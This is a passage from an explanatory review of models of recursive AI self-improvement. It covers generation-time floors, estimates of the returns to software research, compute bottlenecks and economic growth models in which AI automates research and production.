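Solomonoff's series, in Ord's version, meets both conditions because each generation is half as long as the one before. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generations in any real loop can keep getting shorter like this forever. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. The sixth doubling ends halfway through month 48, so at the end of that month, when speed in the ideal model becomes infinite, speed has grown 64-fold. It then continues to grow exponentially, doubling every month.

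The table shows the effect of other floors.

| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by month 48 | Month of tenth doubling (1,024-fold) | Month of 20th doubling (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16-fold | 84.0 | 144.0 |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| 1 week | 256-fold | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 day | 2,048-fold | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| none | infinite | 48.0 | 48.0 |

Any floor on generation time, even one day, removes the infinity. A longer floor delays finite milestones more. With a floor of one month, millionfold growth comes about 13 months later than in the ideal model, and with a floor of one day it comes about a week later. The practical question is therefore how long the shortest generation is, which the theorem does not determine.

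A sudden floor is also a generous assumption, because part of every cycle, such as manufacturing or a physical test, more likely takes the same time however fast the researchers think. If one month of the first 24 is fixed in this way and the other 23 halve with each doubling, the doublings take 24, 12.5, 6.75 and 3.9 months, gradually approaching the same one-month limit. By month 48, speed has grown 16-fold instead of 64-fold.

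### Generation times in AI development

Ord gives order-of-magnitude estimates of the generation times for several loops in AI development. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their actual figures, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

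Enlarging the research workforce is another fast loop. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training human researchers takes years. But the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, and experiments are getting larger.

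The length of a step matters most when it is similar to the doubling time. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. AI development is less smooth. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three to six a year, so efficiency doubles every five to eight months. If one pass through the pretraining loop also takes months, a continuous equation is only a rough approximation.

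### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects generation times to fall and then stop falling, and describes four phases of progress that would result. Before AI does much of the research, progress is exponential at a pace set by people. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once generation times cannot fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much faster pace set by machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

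The third phase depends on the assumption that each generation improves capability by a constant factor, which Ord finds plausible. If each generation added only a constant amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential.

During the second phase, a blow-up model could fit very well. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 60 months. If no generation can take less than one month, this pattern holds for the first 50 months, while the growth rate rises sixfold, and then fails. An analyst who fitted a hyperbola in month 40 would find strong evidence of a blow-up 20 months later, but the blow-up would not happen. Ord adds that the growth rate would probably rise more slowly towards the end of the phase, which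 might give some warning.

Progress could end well below the best possible intelligence. Ord lists several possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it.

Ord stresses that none of this makes fast progress safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

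### Overlapping loops and improvement without retraining

Starting new projects before earlier ones end, as laboratories do, makes progress smoother and faster, but the theorem still applies. Thirty teams with one-month loops, starting a day apart, would deliver an improvement every day. But an improvement that builds on another has to wait for it, so no chain of improvements grows by more than one link a month. The equation with a fixed delay describes the extreme case, in which new work starts at every moment, and it doesn't blow up either.

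Loops of different lengths are a more serious difficulty. The shortest loop determines how short a cycle can get, and Ord himself puts it at seconds. An AI system can become more capable without retraining by writing itself better tools or keeping notes on what worked. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture. They count any reusable product of thought, from a proof to a piece of software, as part of a feedback loop if it saves effort later. They also describe a third kind of loop, which does not have to wait for a new model either. In it, AI systems specialise, become more efficient and use what they save to specialise further.

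Ord answers that the short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they soon run out of improvements unless the rest advances too. A scaffold that keeps redesigning itself around an unchanged model might make some gains, but Ord doubts that it would take off. For example, if better scaffolding can at most triple what a given model achieves, capability triples soon after each new model arrives and then stays level until the next one, so long-run progress is only as fast as training. If scaffolding had no such limit, progress could be as fast as the short loop, and a minimum of a few seconds per loop would hardly slow it.

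The theorem can't be used to choose between these cases, because the answer depends on how quickly the gains from each loop run out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, gives some support to Ord's side. It distinguishes changes to the model, to the software around it, and to the procedure that produces the improvements. A system can get steadily better at its tasks while that procedure stays the same, and a more capable system isn't necessarily better at improving itself. A loop that raises performance without improving the next round of research adds nothing to the feedback. This evidence is about current systems, however, and researchers are already trying to build ones that also revise the procedure.

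Generation times could also keep falling if each model made the next one quicker to train. Ord discusses a version of this idea by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which blow-up would occur if training time kept falling indefinitely and quickly enough. Eth and Davidson do not claim that it would fall this way, and Ord expects it to reach a minimum.

### Physical limits on speed and computing power

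Physics alone sets a minimum time for each loop. No signal can cross a 300-metre data centre in less than a microsecond, so a loop that involves the whole building must take at least that long. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out an infinity. It has no other use, because in Solomonoff's series the doublings become shorter than a microsecond only after speed has increased 70-trillion-fold.

Jafari and colleagues look instead for limits on how much improvement a data centre can produce each second. A data centre loses part of its electricity in conversion and spends part on cooling. The rest limits the number of bits it can erase, because according to Landauer's principle each erasure takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. One gigawatt is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second. Today's chips are nowhere near this efficient, so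 the limit leaves a great deal of room. The speed of memory and the speed of the connections between machines impose two more limits, and the lowest of the three gives a maximum rate of useful processing, φ. Jafari and colleagues then write

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) φ(t)

where I is capability and Φ(I) describes how much more improvement a capable system gets out of the same processing.

A limit on power does not by itself rule out blow-up. Jafari and colleagues' theorem also requires Φ to fail the integral test for blow-up, which it does if Φ grows at most linearly with I. If Φ were I^1.1, capability could become infinite on a constant supply of electricity, because each bit processed would yield more improvement than the last. The power caps that the paper proposes as a safety measure would slow improvement in any case, but they would guarantee that there is no blow-up only if the returns to capability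 were weak enough to meet the same condition.

The Bekenstein bound on information storage is a more decisive limit. It implies that a region of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so a machine inside it has a finite number of possible states. Any measure of capability that is finite for every state therefore has a maximum, but that maximum is too remote to be useful for forecasting.

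Genewein and colleagues think more ordinary obstacles will matter first. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect growth to level off in an S-curve well before any blow-up. Chip factories take time to build, and experiments on weather, living organisms or economies run in real time unless a simulation is good enough to replace them. If AI systems need such experiments to form new scientific concepts, their progress could slow to the pace of experimental science. Each loop also needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, and people may be unable to judge systems more capable than they are.

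They don't claim to know when these obstacles will take effect. They think self-improvement could fizzle out quickly, grow hyperbolically for a while or do anything in between. They suggest looking for scaling laws that would predict the plateau from the early part of the curve. That may be hard, because a distant ceiling barely affects early data. In the logistic equation, which Ord uses as a model of the final phase, a ceiling 100 times above the present level lowers today's growth rate by only 1%.

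## AI that automates its own software research

Most recent models of self-improving AI describe a loop in which AI systems improve AI software. Software here means everything except the chips: training methods, model designs, data and the programs built around a model. Better software can run on existing chips immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Making one substitution in economists' existing equation for how research produces ideas gives the power law.

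### The law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a 2024 study by a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(−β)E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, meaning the useful work it gets from a given amount of computing. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort achieves. The exponent λ measures the benefit of a larger effort. Most models set λ at 1 or below, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

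With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips c. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = cA, and the law becomes

dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The excess exponent ε is therefore λ − β. Growth blows up if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so forecasters can estimate it from the history of human research.

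Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI systems that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one system needs two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts 1.5 months, the third about 1.1, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

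In terms of r, the time to blow-up is 1/(β(r − 1)g0). The table assumes that β is 1 and that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, which makes g0 about 1.85 a year. The doubling time is a recent estimate for training, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also uses.

| r | Years to blow-up | Years to 1,000-fold efficiency |
|---|---|---|
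| 1.89 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.07 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.02 | 27 | 3.5 |
| 1 | never | 3.7 |
| 0.83 | never | 7.1 |

All these dates would come sooner if full automation raised the growth rate at the start, as most researchers expect. They depend on β as well as r. With β at 0.25 instead of 1, every blow-up takes four times as long.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before, and the example ends when the growth rate has risen tenfold, after about 17 months. The reciprocal of the growth rate falls linearly to zero at blow-up, so a tenfold rise means that nine-tenths of the time to blow-up has passed. In their equation, A becomes infinite about two months later. (Their dates are slightly later than the table's because they let the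 whole first doubling take 4.5 months.) A λ of 1.40 is unusual because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, blow-up takes 26 months instead of 19.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how much each change improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that r is above 1.

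Epoch AI also studied four other fields, but for each it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of authors publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates of r as 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. None is significantly above 1. The computer vision estimate measures improvement in the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures improvement in the amount of data needed, whereas the number of AI researchers that can run on a chip depends on the cost of running them. Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess result, but chess is a narrow field, so the result is limited evidence about AI research. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3.

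Eth and Davidson think efficiency data leave out much of the progress in AI. They suggest that techniques applied after the main training run might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips is fixed. Both doublings are judgements rather than measurements, and without them most of the range would lie below 1.

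*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models, the most relevant field, in two ways. The first measures effort by the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning, and gives 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Of the paper's three fields of AI, only language models have an interval wholly above 1. But this count excludes work on ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. If that outside effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher.

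The second estimate is based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Training efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, spending on compute (computing power) at 1.3 and staff numbers at 0.85. Compute made up about two-thirds of research spending and staff one-third. Weighted by these shares, the inputs grew at 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.96. Measuring effort this way halves the estimate of r, taking it from above the critical value to below it.

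Chan and colleagues also point out that all the AI data come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some of the progress credited to software may be due to more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when training uses a lot of compute. If extra chips did account for some of the progress, r would be lower than historical estimates when the stock of chips is fixed.

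### More researchers or better ones

Ord objects that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that if only the amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models.

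Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do on a given number of chips, from capability, the share of research tasks that it can do. The tasks complement one another, so progress on some adds little without progress on the rest. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the AI workforce. Growth blows up only if both kinds of progress have returns above 1.

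The return to efficiency is the r of the simpler model. Tadepalli estimates it mainly from the compute needed to run AI, which is the right measure for this purpose. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has been falling at a rate of 1.17 a year, and pooling this with three estimates for training gives 0.92. Dividing by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Under the assumptions of the table above, blow-up is almost eight years away at the central value and about four months away at the top of the interval, and it never happens at the bottom.

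The return to capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that probability. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

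### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is implausible because good ideas get harder to find. For example, the chip industry came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

The law of idea production already allows for diminishing returns, through β. They prevent blow-up only if they are steep enough to bring r below 1, and in the chip industry they were not. Effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson give a similar figure for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think it may be too high. These estimates also count spending on equipment, so r would be lower for labour alone. Thorstad's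 example still shows that ideas can get much harder to find without bringing r close to 1.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. A measure that rises with log A still becomes infinite on the same date as A, but it rises much more slowly. Under hyperbolic growth, it gains the same amount each time the time left halves. If each doubling of efficiency adds 50 points to a chess rating and growth stops after a millionfold improvement, the rating will have gained about 1,000 points, roughly the gap between a competent club player and the world champion. The argument therefore mainly concerns how much intelligence accelerating growth would produce, rather than whether growth accelerates.

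### Experiments need compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not add chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls this limit the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Millions of AI researchers might produce excellent ideas but have to wait for chips to test them.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads firms to use 2% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what blow-up requires on a fixed stock of chips:

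- If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ is larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, λ/3 has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill calculate that the middle case divides every estimate of r by three. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others also end up below 1.

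Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, to estimate how much the firms increased their compute per employee in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute a minor obstacle.

They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the firm's biggest training runs. In that case, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a firm can run, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

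Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the critical value.

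Over the next few years, whether σ is slightly above or slightly below 1 may matter less than the theory suggests. A value slightly below 1 rules out blow-up but still allows a very large acceleration. If labour and compute start out equally important and σ is below 1, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is 2-fold for a σ of 0.5, about 30-fold for 0.83 and about 270-fold for 0.89.

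Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If somebody finds a way to train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can experiment at that scale. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, check them for errors before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

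Whether more efficient experiments help depends on how large they have to be. If firms use every efficiency gain to train more capable models, and must test new ideas on models that capable, a fixed stock of chips always allows the same number of tests. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Very small experiments have been informative in the past, but they may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

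### How many years of progress fit into one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, takes a middle position on compute by setting σ to 1. It simulates what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. Each simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

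| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, allowing for compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ, allowing for compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the immediate speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their overall estimates implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, but their separate estimates of each source of the gain implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

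Their median r starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. They double it for gains in capability and raise it again for techniques applied after training, which brings it to 4. Then they lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware offers. Finally they allow for returns getting worse by 2030, which leaves 1.2. The result depends heavily on the discount for compute. Davidson and Houlden take off a quarter where Ho and Whitfill would take off two-thirds, and the larger discount would bring the final figure to about 0.5. (Davidson and Houlden's separate discount for hardware may cover part of the same effect.)

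They base the limit on total improvement on a comparison with the brain. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations and that training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100. They allow for a further improvement of 10^4 to 10^10 times, because the brain receives little data, much of it irrelevant, and is limited by biology. They describe their estimate of the limit as partly guesswork.

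Because of this limit, none of the simulations can blow up. Software doubled every three months before automation, so with the median speed-up the first doubling takes 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, and software would become infinitely good after 11 months. In the simulation, however, r falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress speeds up for about the first two of the 11 factors of ten and then slows down.

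Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of recent AI progress, from software and compute combined.

| Progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They add that progress will not be 30 times faster over a year unless AI finds a radically different approach.

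The first row depends little on whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. At eight times the old pace, a single year contains eight years of software progress without any further acceleration, provided that progress doesn't slow down too soon. At the median speed-up, ten years of overall progress in one year requires sustained acceleration. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that earlier AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. A version of the model that includes this gradual build-up gave much the same results.

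### A measured r and the far future

Estimates of r describe the range of efficiency that researchers have already covered. According to the data Eth and Davidson use, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of nearly 100,000 between 2012 and 2023. Ord's point about the integral test applies because this record is finite. A measured r above 1 shows only that growth would accelerate under present conditions. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

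*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a more immediate way for it to fall. Suppose AI training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if that process eventually needs no computing at all, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

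An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### How far AI speeds up research today

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that develop it, but it has not fully automated that work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

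These figures measure how much work AI does, but research may not speed up in proportion. If coding takes half a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect more direct evidence of the speed-up, most of it from people's own estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

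Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that the return to research effort is about 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency requires about 15% more effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, about 60% of what is needed, though they think the figure has been rising.

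The threshold is as uncertain as r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2, and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the level they think AI has already reached. They found no data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, so outsiders must rely largely on employees' impressions of how much it helps.

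## An economy in which AI automates research and production

The software models in the previous section keep the stock of chips fixed. But AI companies buy more chips every year, and if AI makes the economy more productive, they will have more money to spend on them. This adds an economic feedback loop in which better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Machines have the same role here as people in Kremer's population model, but their number can grow faster because people take about 20 years to grow up.

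Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple version in which people make all the goods and machines do all the research:

dK/dt = sAL

dA/dt = KA^(1−β)

Here K is the stock of machines, A is technology, L is a fixed number of workers and s is the share of output invested in machines. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When some output is invested in machines, growth blows up if β is below 1. For example, if β is 0.5, technology improves only as t² if the stock of machines is fixed, but becomes infinite in finite time if the stock can grow.

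### Automation with steady growth

Automation need not accelerate growth. Aghion and colleagues model production as many tasks, each done by people until machines take it over. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of any one limits total output.

Suppose σ is below 1 and machines take over a constant fraction f of the tasks people still do each year. The same workers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so labour per task rises exponentially. In the long run, output grows at f/(1−σ). With σ = 0.5 and f = 1%, that is 2% a year. Machines do 63% of tasks after a century and 95% after three centuries, yet growth is still 2%. Machines' share of income also levels off, at about a third in one simulation, because goods made by machines get cheaper as they get more plentiful.

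The same process can keep research progress exponential. Under the law of idea production, a constant number of human researchers makes slower and slower progress, but this slowdown can be avoided if they too concentrate on fewer tasks each year. The result is exact only if automation is the sole source of progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, either growth or machines' share of income tends to rise.

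### Automation with blow-up

When machines do every task in production, output is AK, and its growth rate is roughly the rate of technical progress plus sA. If A grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of output. Output then grows as a double exponential but remains finite on every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion. Their Type II explosion is a finite-time blow-up, which occurs if all research is automated and β is below 1.

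Partial automation is enough if σ is exactly 1. Let a be the automated share of production tasks and b the automated share of research tasks, and let output be proportional to A^η. The outcome depends on the loop gain:

loop gain = η/(1−a) × b/β

The first factor is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the stock rises by 1%. If their product, the gain, is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger percentage increase than the one before, and growth blows up. If the gain is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

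The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof of this condition. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a shorter proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof replaces K and A with powers of themselves chosen to remove the diminishing returns, so that each new variable's rate of change depends only on the other variable. Combining the two equations gives a power law, whose integral converges exactly when the loop gain is above 1.

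Automating research may not be enough to cause a blow-up. Economic studies of American research suggest a β of about 3 for the economy as a whole. With this value and η = 1, the formula gives a blow-up under fully automated research only if machines also do more than two-thirds of production. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of such models, similarly concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

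If σ is above 1, machines can replace people entirely, and accumulating capital can cause a blow-up even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues consider a σ below 1 more natural, partly because a blow-up seems too easy to get when σ is above 1. With σ below 1, a blow-up from automation requires automating every task.

### A network of research sectors

Progress in one field of research often helps another. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would run more AI researchers, who would improve the software. This technological loop operates alongside an economic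 loop, in which higher output finances more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Neither loop has to be strong enough alone, as a small example with two sectors shows. Software follows the law of idea production from the previous section, with AI doing all the research on a stock of chips c. Yearly spending on chips is proportional to A^η, where A is now software efficiency. The growth rates of software and chips, gA and gc, then obey

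dgA/dt = gA[(λ − β)gA + λgc]

dgc/dt = gc[ηgA − gc]

The ratio of the two rates settles at a constant value, after which software follows the power law with

ε = [λ(1 + η) − β]/(1 + λ)

This is positive when r, the returns to research, is above 1/(1 + η). With a fixed stock of chips, r had to be above 1. If tenfold better software doubles spending on chips, η is 0.3 and the threshold falls to 0.77, which is below the estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. Software progress that would slow down on a fixed stock of chips can therefore blow up when better software increases spending on chips.

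The table uses λ = 1 and β = 1.2, so r is 0.83. It assumes that software efficiency now grows at a rate of 1.85 a year, as in the previous section, and that the ratio of growth rates has already settled.

| η | Rise in chip spending from tenfold better software | ε | Years to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6-fold | 0 | never |
| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 0.025 | 22 |
| 0.30 | 2.0-fold | 0.05 | 11 |
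| 0.38 | 2.4-fold | 0.09 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 0.15 | 3.6 |

Davidson and colleagues simulate their own, larger model, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Such a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter because software is already close to its critical value. In the two-sector example, if r is 0.96, one of the estimates for language models, an η of only about 0.04 is enough to cross the threshold.

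For the same reason, a predicted blow-up date six years away is sensitive to r. In the example, with η fixed at 0.38, raising r by one standard error of the chess estimate, from 0.83 to 0.98, brings the blow-up forward from six years to three. Lowering r by the same amount, to 0.68, prevents the blow-up. The starting growth rate matters much less. If software improves 10% more slowly at the start, the blow-up comes after 6.7 years instead of six.

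The last part of the growth is also physically implausible. In the six-year case, after three years software is about 2,200 times as efficient and there are nine times as many chips. Two years later, software has improved more than 400-million-fold and there are over 300 times as many chips as at the start. Chip factories and power stations would have to multiply almost as fast. The first three years are far easier to imagine because they require the number of chips only to roughly double each year, and they already include the 2,200-fold improvement in software.

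### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower change, because the tasks that machines can't do will hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an argument by Charles Jones, the economist behind the law of idea production, who calls the tasks that limit output weak links. Jones points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed at around 2% a year.

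Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might be a third.

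| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. These gains exclude any effect of AI on research, so an AI that also found ways to automate physical work would produce larger ones. Aghion and colleagues distinguish the same two cases. If physical tasks are essential, infinite intelligence does not by itself give infinite output. But output also blows up if that intelligence speeds up progress in physical technology enough, unless it meets natural limits. For example, thermodynamics caps the efficiency of power stations that run on heat.

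To estimate how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge the share of each that machines did in different years. For American business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, because better machines would have helped only with tasks that were already cheap.

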